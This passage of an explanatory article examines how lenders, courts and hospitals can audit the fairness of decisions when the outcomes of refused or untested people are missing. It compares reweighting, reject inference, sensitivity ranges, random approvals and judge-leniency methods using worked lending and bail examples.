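To estimate the city figures, Kallus and Zhou weighted the data so that each combination of police precinct and racial group matched its share of the city's population. They assumed that residents in each combination resembled the people officers had stopped there, even in the 30 recorded reasons for suspicion. Most residents had given officers no such reason, so the experiment is better evidence that rates equalised among the people stopped can differ between racial groups across the city than of how many innocent people the model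 would have targeted.

### Giving some borrowers more weight

Kallus and Zhou's repair is to make past borrowers stand in for refused applicants with similar files. Each borrower gets a weight of 1 divided by the chance that the old policy would approve someone with that file. The new model's estimated true positive rate is then

total weight of repaid borrowers whom the new model approves / total weight of all repaid borrowers.

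The lender in the earlier example approved 15 of its 20 strong files and five of its 20 weak ones. Twelve of the strong borrowers and three of the weak ones repaid. Each strong borrower gets a weight of 4/3 and each weak one gets 4, so the repaid loans have total weights of 16 for strong borrowers and 12 for weak ones. A new model that approves only strong files has an estimated true positive rate of 16/28, or 57%, compared with 80% without weights. The weighted figure matches the doubly robust estimate.

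The weights only need to be proportional to the correct ones within each group. An auditor can therefore use a separate dataset that describes the population but contains no outcomes, as Kallus and Zhou did with census data for New York.

Like the doubly robust estimator, reweighting assumes that borrowers and refused applicants with the same file would repay at the same rate, and that some people with each kind of file got loans. Lending data can violate the second assumption for a large share of applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender that published records of both its loans and its refusals. LendingClub funded none of the applications with credit scores below 660, which were about 46% of the total, and none of the 23,097 with no usable score. Reweighting the 53,367 people who got loans therefore can't show how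 these applicants, more than half of the total, would have repaid.

LendingClub's files on refused applicants and funded loans are also hard to compare. For refused applicants, it recorded the amount requested, but for funded loans it recorded the amount after any reduction by its credit department. A weighting model could treat this difference in record-keeping as a difference between people.

*Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* (De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption about identical files with the assumption that good payers and defaulters each come in several overlapping types. The old policy may have made some types rarer among borrowers, but the method works only if it didn't change what people of each type look like. An algorithm works out the types from the borrowers' outcomes and the full pool of applications, then weights the borrowers so that each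 type has the same share as it does among all applicants. One version works even if the repayment records don't include each borrower's group, provided the application data do.

On simulated data, the uncorrected fairness gaps were wrong by 25 to 40 points on average when selection was strongest. With the correction, the error rose only slightly as selection became stronger. The simulation favoured the method, because the researchers generated the data from the kind of types the method assumes and supplied the correct number of types. A lender would have to estimate that number from its own data, which earlier experiments suggest it could do accurately. However, no weighting could account for a type of good payer who had never received a loan.

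### Filling in the outcomes of refused applicants

A lender can predict whether each refused applicant would have repaid and add the prediction to its data, instead of weighting borrowers. This is imputation, which lenders call reject inference. In the simplest version, the lender trains a model on borrowers and applies it to refused applicants.

Amanda Coston, Ashesh Rambachan and Alexandra Chouldechova tested this approach in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, using 7,414 applications for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else. Since nobody knew whether the refused applicants would have defaulted, the researchers fitted models of funding and default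 to a fifth of the applications and used them to generate artificial decisions and outcomes.

They then built scoring models with and without imputed outcomes, and tested them on all applicants and on funded applicants alone. Imputation produced more accurate models than training only on funded applicants. Testing on funded applicants alone exaggerated the accuracy of models trained only on those people. It also understated the differences between regions in average predicted risk. Calculating predicted risk doesn't require outcomes, so those differences were understated only because the test left out more than half of the applicants.

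The experiment's artificial defaults depended only on information in the application, so refused applicants were as likely to default as borrowers with identical applications. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the harm from testing on borrowers alone, but it can't show whether imputation works when loan officers know things they don't write down.

Imputed outcomes for refused applicants are predictions, but they can easily be mistaken for evidence. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit-scoring system for small businesses in Malaysia. Its developers built a scorecard from approved applicants and applied it to 264 refused ones. It rated 256 of them high risk, eight medium risk and none low risk, and the developers concluded that the refusals reflected "genuine credit risk indicators". But none of the 264 had received a loan, so there were no repayments to check the ratings against.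 The result shows that the refused businesses looked different from the approved ones, as one would expect if the lender had used similar information to refuse them.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) acknowledges that nobody can measure an imputation method's accuracy without the missing outcomes. The paper instead checks whether the customers a scorecard stops accepting, once its developers add imputed outcomes, include more bad payers than good ones. This is a sensible test of whether a lender would make better decisions, but it uses customers with known outcomes and says little about the refused good payers that an error rate has to count. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) adds that methods can differ in both the accuracy of the scorecard they produce and how much sampling bias they leave, and that lenders may have to trade one against the other.

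Some methods try to allow for information that loan officers never recorded. They rely on a "shadow variable", which predicts repayment but doesn't affect approval once we account for repayment and the other recorded characteristics. Suppose people who have lived at the same address for a long time repay more often, but lenders ignore how long applicants have lived there. If such people are rarer among refused applicants than their other recorded characteristics suggest, the refused applicants would probably repay less often than those characteristics suggest.

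*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a 2013 study that Bücker co-wrote about a German bank. The study used months at the current address as its shadow variable. The bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. Months at the current address had almost no influence on acceptance, as the method requires, but they didn't predict repayment. Their statistical strength as a predictor was 0.33, against a conventional minimum of 10. After weighting, the data held about as much information as 154 applications.

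None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked. Four of the 13 passed the test for having no influence on approval, but none of those four scored above 3 as a predictor of repayment, and the minimum was 10. Only the credit bureau score met that minimum, and it strongly influenced approval. Bücker also found no usable shadow variable among 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014. This is probably because lenders try to use everything that predicts repayment, so a characteristic that predicts it well will usually influence approval too. In Bücker's simulations with a weak shadow variable and a small sample, one correction method gave results further from the truth than ignoring the missing outcomes did.

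Bücker also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that when a lender repeatedly retrains its model, reject inference can raise accuracy, the overall share of correct decisions, while recall collapses. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, which equality of opportunity compares across groups.

### What imputation errors do to the gap

Suppose a lender imputes outcomes for everyone it refused in groups A and B. Its model predicts that 60% of those in group A and 30% of those in group B would have repaid, when the true figures are 50% and 40%. The model therefore overstates the gap between the groups by 20 percentage points, predicting 30 instead of 10.

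Valdrighi and colleagues answer this in Theorem 3.2. For each group, let r be the share of applicants whom the lender refuses, and let ε be the predicted repayment rate among them minus the true rate. Let q be the share of the whole group who repay according to the completed data, which combine real outcomes for borrowers with imputed ones for everyone else. Then

estimated true positive rate = true rate × κ, where κ = 1 − rε/q.

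The formula follows from the definition of the true positive rate. The lender knows the numerator, so only the denominator, the number of good payers in the group, can be wrong. It should be q − rε as a share of the group, but the completed data make it q, so the estimate is off by a factor of (q − rε)/q. For groups A and B, the formula gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share refused (r) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
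| Imputation error (ε) | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Share who repay in the completed data (q) | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| κ | 0.964 | 1.111 |
| True positive rate, actual | 81.25% | 60% |
| True positive rate, estimated | 78.3% | 66.7% |

The gap shrinks from 21.25 points to 11.6, so the lender would think group B's disadvantage was just over half its true size. The same imputation makes the gap in false positive rates look larger, at 20.7 points instead of 15. It also reverses the gap in accuracy, the share of correct decisions. The true figures are 80% for group A and 72% for group B, but the completed data give 77% and 78%.

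Errors of the same size and direction in both groups can still distort the gap between their true positive rates. If the model overestimated repayment by 10 points in both groups, it would predict 60% and 50%. The estimated true positive rates would then be 78.3% and 54.5%, and the gap would look too large, at 23.8 points. A given error distorts group B's rate more because the lender refuses twice as many people in that group and it has fewer good payers. Checking that an imputation model is equally accurate for both groups is therefore not enough to show that the estimated gap is right.

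Valdrighi and colleagues also work out when a small measured gap guarantees a small true gap. To guarantee a true gap of no more than 10 points in a case like this, neither the measured gap nor the difference between the groups' values of rε/q can exceed a limit of just under 5 points. Here those values are 0.036 and −0.111, a difference of nearly 15 points. A real lender doesn't know ε, because it depends on how refused applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from the model's errors on past borrowers, giving more weight to those who resemble refused applicants, so the estimate relies on the same assumptions as reweighting.

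### Using other information as the outcome

Refused applicants often have other debts. If a credit bureau's records show that an applicant kept up with a car loan and two credit cards, an auditor might count that person as someone who would have repaid. Rambachan and colleagues list default on other credit products among the stand-ins economists use for missing outcomes, along with the later health of patients who weren't tested.

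A stand-in can cover people whom the lender never approves, which reweighting can't. But it must mean the same thing for refused applicants as for borrowers, and in each group. Someone who keeps up with a small card balance may be unable to afford a £5,000 loan, and someone refused the loan may fall behind on their cards because of the refusal. People with no other credit have no stand-in. In the Federal Reserve data that Hardt and colleagues used, such missing data was more common among black people, so an audit based on other accounts could leave out a larger share of one group's good payers.

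Experts' judgement could also substitute for the missing outcomes. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) consider cases that experts find so easy that they always decide them the same way. If lenders never approve such people or judges never release them, nobody sees their outcomes. The paper proposes assuming that experts are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues train a model to predict the experts' decisions. When the model predicts a less than 5% chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome, they record the outcome that the experts evidently expected. They reweight the remaining cases.

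The researchers tested the idea on child welfare hotline calls in Allegheny County, using 83,311 reports about 47,305 children. For calls that the agency investigated, they knew whether a child was placed outside the home within two years. Adding the experts' labels to the real data made little difference to measured performance, because call workers had confidently dismissed few calls. The labels helped much more in a second version of the data, in which the researchers replaced some decisions and outcomes with artificial ones. They set those outcomes so that the dismissals were correct, so the experiment shows how much the labels help if that assumption is true, but doesn't test whether it is.

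This assumption can hide the disparity that a fairness audit is meant to find. Suppose again that the lender refuses 200 people in group A and 500 in group B outright, and that 90 and 200 of them would have repaid. If the auditor treats these consistent refusals as correct, all 290 people who would have repaid are counted as defaulters. The true positive rates are then 91.5% and 90%, the same as if the auditor had left everyone refused outright out of the data. Decision-makers may also agree because they follow the same rule, rather than because they have expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that defendants in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release if they are charged with murder, so their detention doesn't mean that a judge predicted they would miss a court date. The researchers leave agreement that comes from shared misconceptions and biases to later work.

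Hospitals often fill in missing outcomes more crudely, by treating untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the effects of this practice when doctors also test some groups less than others, a combination they call disparate censorship. They note that women get too few tests and diagnoses for cardiovascular disease.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 100 men and 100 women have a disease. A model flags 80 of the sick people and 90 of the 900 healthy people of each sex, so it satisfies equalised odds, with illness as the positive outcome. Doctors test 90 of the sick men but only 50 of the sick women, and the model flags 80% of both the tested and the untested sick. The hospital's records count the untested sick, ten men and 50 women, as healthy. The model correctly flagged eight of those men and 40 of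 those women, but the records make these flags look like false positives. Its recorded false positive rate is therefore 10.8% for men and 13.7% for women, and it looks worse for women because doctors missed more of their illnesses.

Chang and Wiens correct for this during training. Their method first trains a model only on tested patients and uses it to estimate each untested patient's chance of being ill. It then retrains the model on these estimates together with the real test results, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. During retraining, it lowers an untested patient's estimate by more if doctors usually test similar patients, because a missing test is more informative about such a patient than about someone doctors would rarely test. The method assumes that a patient's recorded features contain everything relevant to both illness and testing, and that group membership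 affects testing but not illness among patients with the same features.

They measured fairness by comparing the groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. The area between two curves is zero if the groups have the same true positive rate at each false positive rate. In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of the patients and tested the healthier group twice as often. The method produced the smallest median area between the curves, 0.030, but ranked patients slightly less accurately than a model trained only on tested patients (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.815). A model that counted untested patients as healthy had an AUROC of 0.657.

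Chang and Wiens also used hospital records for 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors had tested about 90% of these patients, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct and hid some of them. Their method had an AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Three of the eight other methods had smaller gaps between black and white patients, but one of those three ranked patients worse than chance.

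### Reporting a range instead of one number

Each of these repairs gives a single estimate by assuming that some difference between approved and refused applicants is zero. Sensitivity analysis lets the difference vary and reports every gap that could result. Rambachan and colleagues compare the repayment rate of refused applicants with that of approved applicants who have the same file, and assume the difference stays within limits the researcher chooses. Setting the limits to zero gives the usual single estimate, and making them as wide as possible gives the ranges a lender can establish without any assumptions.

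When the true positive rate is calculated for the lender's own decisions, the only unknown is the number of good payers it refused. When an auditor evaluates a new model, the refused applicants can affect both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. Rambachan and colleagues show how to find the rate's highest and lowest possible values in that case with a standard kind of optimisation, and how to estimate them from a sample.

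Suppose the imputed rates of 60% for group A and 30% for group B come from borrowers with similar files, and the auditor allows each to be wrong by a certain number of points in either direction. The possible gaps in true positive rates are:

| Allowed error in each group | Smallest gap (A minus B) | Largest gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points | 11.6 points |
| 5 points | 6.3 points | 16.6 points |
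| 10 points | 0.6 points | 21.25 points |
| 20 points | −12.7 points | 29.9 points |
| No limit | −31.6 points | 62.5 points |

The auditor can conclude that the lender refuses a larger share of good payers in group B as long as neither estimate is wrong by more than about 10.5 points. Beyond that, the true positive rates might be equal. Rambachan and colleagues call this limit the "breakdown" level. People who know the lender can discuss whether unrecorded information could make refused applicants differ that much from similar borrowers.

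Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loan applications at the same Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded information, a credit score seemed to predict default more accurately for people with higher incomes. They then calculated how much refused applicants would have to differ from similar borrowers for this difference in accuracy to disappear. Changing the assumptions also changed which applicants the scores classed as low or high risk, so the choice of assumptions could affect who gets a loan as well as how fair the lender appears.

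Liu and colleagues find a similar contrast in the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The data determine a single set of best possible compromises if unrecorded information doesn't affect who gets a loan, but only a range without that assumption.

A range is reliable only if the limits assumed for refused applicants' repayment rates are correct. An auditor might reason that loan officers learn useful information from interviews, so refused applicants can't repay more often than borrowers with the same file. If the auditor assumes their repayment rate is at most 10 points lower, the gap lies between 3.3 and 14.6 points. The true gap of 21.25 points is outside that range because, in this example, refused applicants in group B would have repaid more often than estimated, perhaps because the officers had trusted misleading impressions.

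*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) reports better results for a different problem, in which the necessary information exists but is split across datasets that can't be joined person by person. The researchers calculated the range of fairness values consistent with the separate datasets. In tests on 25,000 pairs of datasets, the range always contained the true value, and the average of the possible values was usually close to it. Many of the possible ways to combine the datasets were unrealistic, so the researchers suggest using outside information to narrow the range. These results don't apply to refused applicants, whose outcomes aren't in any dataset.

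A lender can use stand-in outcomes in the same way, without treating them as the true outcomes. If refused applicants fall behind on their other debts only slightly more often than borrowers with similar files, a difference of 10 points in loan repayment is less plausible. Researchers can use Rambachan and colleagues' method to set the limits from such evidence. But someone still has to decide how closely repayment of other debts tracks repayment of the loan, and the lender can check this only for its own borrowers.

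## Can random approvals or differences between decision-makers reveal the missing outcomes?

Instead of guessing how refused applicants would have behaved, the lender could lend to some of them. Suppose it picks 10% of the people it would otherwise refuse, at random within each group, and gives them loans on its standard terms. That means 30 people in group A and 60 in group B. If 15 and 24 of them repay, the lender can estimate that half of the people it refuses in group A would have repaid, and 40% in group B:

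| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Random loans | 30 | 60 |
| Repaid | 15 | 24 |
| Defaulted | 15 | 36 |
| Estimated good payers among all refusals | 150 of 300 | 240 of 600 |
| Estimated true positive rate | 81.25% | 60% |
| Rough 95% range | 76–87% | 53–68% |
| Estimated false positive rate | 25% | 10% |
| Rough 95% range | 20–34% | 8–12% |

The estimates match the true rates because the borrowers in this invented sample repaid in exactly the true proportions. A real sample would usually be slightly off, and the ranges allow for that. The gap in true positive rates probably lies between 12 and 30 points, so the lender can conclude that it refuses a larger share of good payers in group B. From its ordinary records alone, the lender could only tell that the gap was between −31.6 and +62.5 points.

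Reweighting and imputation assume that refused applicants resemble borrowers with the same file. Random approvals don't need this assumption, because the 90 new borrowers differ from the other refused applicants only by chance, even in traits that no one recorded.

The estimated rates describe the lender's ordinary rule, so the auditor must count the 90 random loans as refusals. Counting them as approvals would give true positive rates of 83% and 64% and make the gap look about two points smaller than it is.

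Precision depends on how many refused applicants the lender samples, not on their share of all refusals. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the same 90 loans would give about the same ranges, while sampling 10% of refusals would make the ranges a tenth as wide.

The lender could also give weaker applicants a smaller chance of a random loan, as long as the chance is never zero and the lender records it. This would prevent some defaults but make the estimate less stable, because each weak applicant who got a loan would represent many others.

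### An experiment in South Africa

In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) ran an experiment of this kind with a South African company that made small four-month loans at 200% annual interest. They studied whether such loans help people whom lenders normally turn away and did not measure fairness between groups.

In late 2004, about 3,000 people who had never borrowed from the company applied at eight of its branches. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them as usual. They sorted the rest into 787 marginal refusals and 705 "egregious" ones, which involved problems such as suspected fraud or too much debt. A computer program then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for approval, giving people with better credit scores a 50% chance and the others a 25% chance. The officers, who had financial reasons to avoid risky loans, approved only 53% of those selected.

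That produced 172 loans. Of these borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of the new borrowers the officers had approved as usual. The marginal loans were less profitable than ordinary ones. Karlan and Zinman estimate that the company made about $32 on each marginal loan, though they call the exact figure speculative.

At least 123 of the people whom the officers had first refused were therefore false negatives. For the company's true positive rate, the experiment only narrows the range of possible values. About 1,073 of the ordinary borrowers repaid. Without the experiment, any number of the 1,492 refused applicants might have repaid, so the true positive rate could have been anything from 42% to 100%. Among the 325 applicants whom the program picked, 123 repaid, 49 did not, and the officers refused the other 153 again. If the 325 were typical of the marginal applicants, between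 38% and 85% of those applicants would have repaid. This range is approximate because the program favoured applicants with better credit scores. Nobody lent to the 705 egregious cases, so any number of them might have repaid. Together, these figures give a true positive rate between 44% and 78%.

The experiment lowered the top of the range by more than 20 points but barely raised the bottom. To narrow the range further, the company would have had to lend to everyone the program picked and include the egregious cases in the draw.

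According to the Financial Access Initiative's *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman later worked with a lender in Manila that also accepted some marginal applicants at random. They again wanted to measure how credit affects borrowers.

### Harm, legal duties and cost

In the two-group example, 51 people default on loans that the lender would normally have refused. They may face debt collectors and a worse credit record. Of the 51, 36 belong to group B, which the lender already treats worse, although group B also gets 24 of the 39 loans that are repaid.

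The South African results suggest that such loans can help people on average. Six to twelve months after the applications, surveyors interviewed 626 of the 787 marginal households without telling them about the experiment. Applicants the program had picked were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the others, and their households were about six points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. These figures cover everyone the program picked, whether or not they got a loan, so the effects on those who did were probably about twice as large. Two years on, the picked applicants were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no worse. But they also reported somewhat more stress. According to a summary by J-PAL, a poverty research centre, symptoms of depression fell among men even though stress rose.

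But an average can hide harm to the people who defaulted. The company could take them to court and have their employers deduct money from their wages, yet the average would still look good if the 123 who repaid benefited enough from their loans. The company also left out the riskiest applicants, whom a fairness audit needs to include. The applicants did not know that chance had played a part in the decision. A lender could ask for consent first, but the people who agree may repay more or less reliably than those who decline.

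Many countries require lenders to check that a borrower can afford the loan, which may rule out some random approvals. Suppose these rules bar the lender from lending to the 200 people in group A and the 500 in group B whom it refuses outright. Even if it lent to every other refused applicant, it would learn only that group A's true positive rate lies between 71% and 92%, and group B's between 40% and 90%. It still couldn't tell which group it treats worse. An auditor could instead ask for equal error rates among people who pass the affordability check, but the check itself might turn away more good payers in one group than in the other.

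The share of profit a lender loses to random approvals depends mostly on the lender's size. If a default costs four and a half times what a repaid loan earns, as it does for Hardt and colleagues' imaginary lender, the 90 random loans lose as much as about 190 repaid loans would earn, which is almost a third of the profit on the lender's ordinary loans. A lender with 100 times as many applicants could get the same precision for about 0.3% of its profit.

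In some fields, deciding at random is unacceptable, and Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of releasing defendants by a coin flip. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting recovery in neurological patients, some of whose outcomes no one ever observes. Whether doctors see an outcome can depend on the judgements the model is meant to support and on bedside observations missing from the data. The usual statistical corrections are therefore hard to justify, and the study relies on experts' opinions about what would have happened.

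### What a lender loses by never exploring

In reply to the objection about cost, Kilbertus and colleagues argue that a lender may stay less profitable and less fair than it could be if it never lends to the kinds of applicants it has always refused.

In their model, the lender sets c, the share of loans that must be repaid for it to break even. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default loses c, and a refusal earns nothing. Suppose some kinds of applicants would repay often enough to be profitable, but the lender's starting rule refuses all of them. The lender's data then contain no one like them. A new rule that keeps refusing them scores as well on those data as one that approves them, so the lender can pick the worse rule without seeing any sign of a mistake.

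Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update "non-exploring" if everyone whom the old rule would refuse would also be refused under the new one. Common learning methods behave like this when their model makes no errors on the data it has, because errors are what prompt them to change. Now suppose a lender starts out too strict, and that in round t its update is non-exploring with probability at least 1 − δₜ. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the probability of its still not having the best rule at the end is at least

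1 − (δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_T).

If the lender has at most a 1% chance of exploring in each of ten rounds, it has at least a 90% chance of still being stuck after the tenth. The proof assumes that the lender leaves every decision to the learning method, so it doesn't cover a manager who explores by temporarily lowering the cutoff.

An example using the credit scores from Hardt and colleagues illustrates the problem. An imaginary new bank needs 70% of its loans to be repaid and starts with a fixed cutoff between 500 and 800. It collects repayment data above that cutoff, fits a model and uses it to set a new rule. When the bank began at 650 or higher, the new rule was essentially useless, however much data the bank had collected, because the data covered only good scores and the model extrapolated badly to the rest. Some banks that began with lower cutoffs ended up with nearly the best possible rule.

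The remedy is an "exploring" policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. One version approves everyone predicted to be profitable and gives the others a lower chance the less profitable they are predicted to be. The policy doesn't have to be random, as long as it reaches every kind of applicant. For example, a lender could approve every hundredth applicant it would otherwise refuse.

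Kilbertus and colleagues tested such policies for 200 rounds on records of defendants scored by COMPAS, the risk tool that Mishler and colleagues also studied. The policies chose whom to release, and learned only from the people they released. The rules with fixed cutoffs did slightly better at first, but after about 100 rounds the exploring policies had achieved more in total, even counting their early mistakes. The exploring policies also had consistently smaller differences in release rates between white defendants and everyone else.

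The test supports the claim about profit more strongly than the claim about fairness. Kilbertus and colleagues measured fairness by demographic parity, so they don't show that exploring narrows the gap in true positive rates. In one of their two artificial examples, the more profitable policy had a larger gap in approval rates unless they added a penalty for that gap. They also treated the COMPAS records as complete, though they acknowledge that some outcomes are probably missing. The later benefits also go to different people from those who default during the early rounds.

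### Learning from the most lenient judge

Some institutions already have a kind of random approval. Many courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges release far more people than others. Whether a borderline defendant goes home then depends partly on luck. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues use this to compare an algorithm with human judges, through a method they call contraction. With invented numbers, it works like this:

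1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge had 1,000 cases and released 900 people, of whom 135 later missed a court date.
2. Choose a stricter release rate at which to test the algorithm, such as 70%.
3. Rank the 900 released people by the algorithm's risk score and remove the 200 riskiest. Suppose 60 of those 200 missed court.
4. Count the failures among the 700 who remain. There are 75, or 7.5% of the judge's 1,000 cases.
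5. Compare this with a judge who really did release 70% of a similar caseload. If 100 of that judge's 1,000 defendants missed court, the algorithm did better at the same release rate.

The judges' caseloads are comparable because cases were assigned to them at random. The method doesn't require data on what the judges noticed in the courtroom, and it doesn't fill in missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

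Contraction can't test release rates above 90%, because no judge released that large a share of defendants, so the outcomes at those rates are unknown. It also assumes the algorithm would detain the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained, so the comparison is inaccurate if the algorithm would have released some of them. The count is reliable only if the most lenient judge has decided enough cases.

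Contraction gives a failure rate per case, but equalised odds depends on the release rates among people who would return to court and among those who would not. The same records give a range for each of these rates. Here, release is the positive decision and returning to court is the positive outcome. Of the 700 people the algorithm kept, 625 came back, as did 140 of the 200 it removed. Any number of the remaining 100 might have come back, so the algorithm's true positive rate lies between 625/865 and 625/765, or 72% and 82%. Its false positive rate lies between 32% and 56%. An auditor could calculate these ranges separately for each racial group, but a judge who is lenient towards one group may be strict towards another, which would make the ranges for the second group much wider.

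### A judge who releases everyone

If a judge released every defendant in a randomly assigned set of cases, no outcomes would be missing for those cases. No such judge exists, but *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates how much misconduct such a judge would have seen in New York City. It uses 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, divided among 268 bail judges, and defines misconduct as missing court or being arrested for a new crime before trial.

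They wanted the error rates of an algorithm that recommends whom to release. They had built it from the records of released defendants, without using race, and set it to release 73% of people, as the judges did. Four unknown numbers stand between the records and those error rates, two for each race. One, μ, is the share of the group who would commit misconduct if released. The other, ρ, is the share whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. If t is the share of the group whom the algorithm would release, then

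release rate among people who would commit misconduct = ρ / μ,

release rate among people who would not = (t − ρ) / (1 − μ).

To estimate μ for one race, Arnold and colleagues plot the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate. They fit a line or curve to these points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. They estimate ρ the same way, replacing the misconduct rate with the share of released people who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm would also have released.

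Suppose judges who release 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct among 20%, 23%, 26% and 29% of those they release. Extending that line gives a misconduct rate of 32% if everyone were released. The results for the judge who releases 90% already put the rate between 26.1% and 36.1%, depending on how many of the remaining 10% would commit misconduct. The 32% estimate assumes that the trend among lenient judges continues to full release. It is too low if the last few defendants are much more dangerous than the trend implies. Nobody can check this without releasing them, but the assumption matters less when the lenient judges release more people.

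Arnold and colleagues obtained these values:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Algorithm would release, and would commit misconduct (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Release rate among those who would not | about 85% | about 82% |

The last row is a rough calculation from the overall release rate and a 10.4-point racial gap in recommendations, taking the two groups to be the same size. If release is the positive decision and good conduct the positive outcome, as in lending, it contains the true positive rates, and the row above it contains the false positive rates. Only the gap in false positive rates was statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithm therefore violates equalised odds, but the data don't show that it violates equality of opportunity.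 (Arnold and colleagues treat misconduct as the positive outcome, so they use different names for these rates.)

The main result is an average of two racial gaps in release recommendations, one among people who would commit misconduct and one among people who would not, weighted by the number of people in each category. On average, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler algorithm had a gap of 6.7 points. This average can be near zero even when an algorithm violates equalised odds, because a gap that favours one race among people who would not commit misconduct can cancel a gap that favours the other race among people who would.

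They also calculated the average gap using released defendants alone, and it was only 1.2 points smaller. Missing outcomes therefore made little difference here, but they may matter more in lending, because the lender in the running example refuses 45% of applicants, while New York judges detained about 27% of defendants.

An auditor who wants a decision-maker's own error rates, instead of an algorithm's, needs to extrapolate only one number per group, which for a lender is the share of all applicants who would repay a loan. The lender knows that 65% of group A's applicants and 36% of group B's received a loan and repaid it. If extrapolating from differences between its loan officers showed that 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, the true positive rates would be 65/80 = 81.25% and 36/60 = 60%. These rates are sensitive to the extrapolation, though. If the auditor instead put group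 B's repayment rate at 50%, its true positive rate would appear to be 72%, and the gap between the groups would shrink by more than half.

Most research that uses differences between judges assumes that a strict judge would never release someone whom a lenient judge would detain. In a longer version of the paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) stress that their method doesn't need this assumption. Judges can disagree about who is dangerous, as long as the overall trend still extends to full release.

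Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the same extrapolation to repair an algorithm. Black defendants were more likely than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct to have a previous felony conviction, so an algorithm that counts convictions rates them as riskier. The researchers estimated the racial difference in each input among people with the same potential for misconduct, subtracted it, and fitted a new model. This removed an average gap of 2.5 points in the risk scores. The new model's squared error was also 12.1% lower than the original's, because the new model also corrected for the missing outcomes. But the adjustment uses each defendant's race, which may be unlawful in the United States. The researchers suggest that their methods could also be used in lending.

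### Do the officers disagree about typical applicants?

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) shows what differences between decision-makers can reveal with and without strong assumptions. It treats the assigned loan officer as an instrumental variable, something that affects the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. Officers must approve similar applicants at different rates, and their assignment must be unrelated to anything unrecorded that affects repayment.

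Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants with the same file to a strict officer, who approves 50% of them, or a lenient one, who approves 70%. For every 100 applicants each officer sees, the strict officer makes 45 loans that are repaid and the lenient officer makes 59. The lenient officer's 20 extra approvals add 14 repaid loans, a repayment rate of 70%. Chen and colleagues show that this is also the repayment rate of all applicants with that file if, roughly, the applicants the officers disagree about are as likely to repay, on average, as the rest.

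This would hold if the file contained everything that predicts repayment, or if any unrecorded information the officers used was unrelated to repayment. But officers usually disagree about borderline applicants, because both approve the obviously reliable ones and refuse the obviously risky ones. Chen and colleagues therefore consider the condition too strong for many real cases, and note that earlier work on differences between decision-makers overlooked the need for it.

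Without it, they calculate a range. At least 59 of every 100 applicants would repay, because 59 of the lenient officer's borrowers did, and at most 89 would, because the other 11 defaulted. A third, stricter officer may narrow this range. If that officer approves 60 of every 100 applicants and 25 of them default, at most 75 of the 100 would repay. The lenient officer's true positive rate is then at least 59/75, or 79%, instead of 59/89, or 66%. Contraction would not use the third officer's results. Chen and colleagues prove that the range can't be narrowed further without more assumptions.

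They used these results to train models and tested them on 10,459 approved home-loan applications with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned applicants to them at random, and hid the outcomes of everyone these officers refused. The officers had information about repayment that the models were not given. Giving more weight to some borrowers corrects only for recorded differences, and it worked about as well as ignoring the hidden outcomes. Training on the ranges gave more accurate models, and the advantage grew as the officers' extra information had more influence on approvals.

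The ranges did better than the exact formula even when the formula's condition was true. Chen and colleagues think this is because the formula divides by an estimated difference between officers, so small errors in that estimate can make the result unstable. They measured accuracy, not error rates by group. The experiment also began with approved applications, so it couldn't include people whom every real lender had refused.

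### Does automated lending still have these differences?

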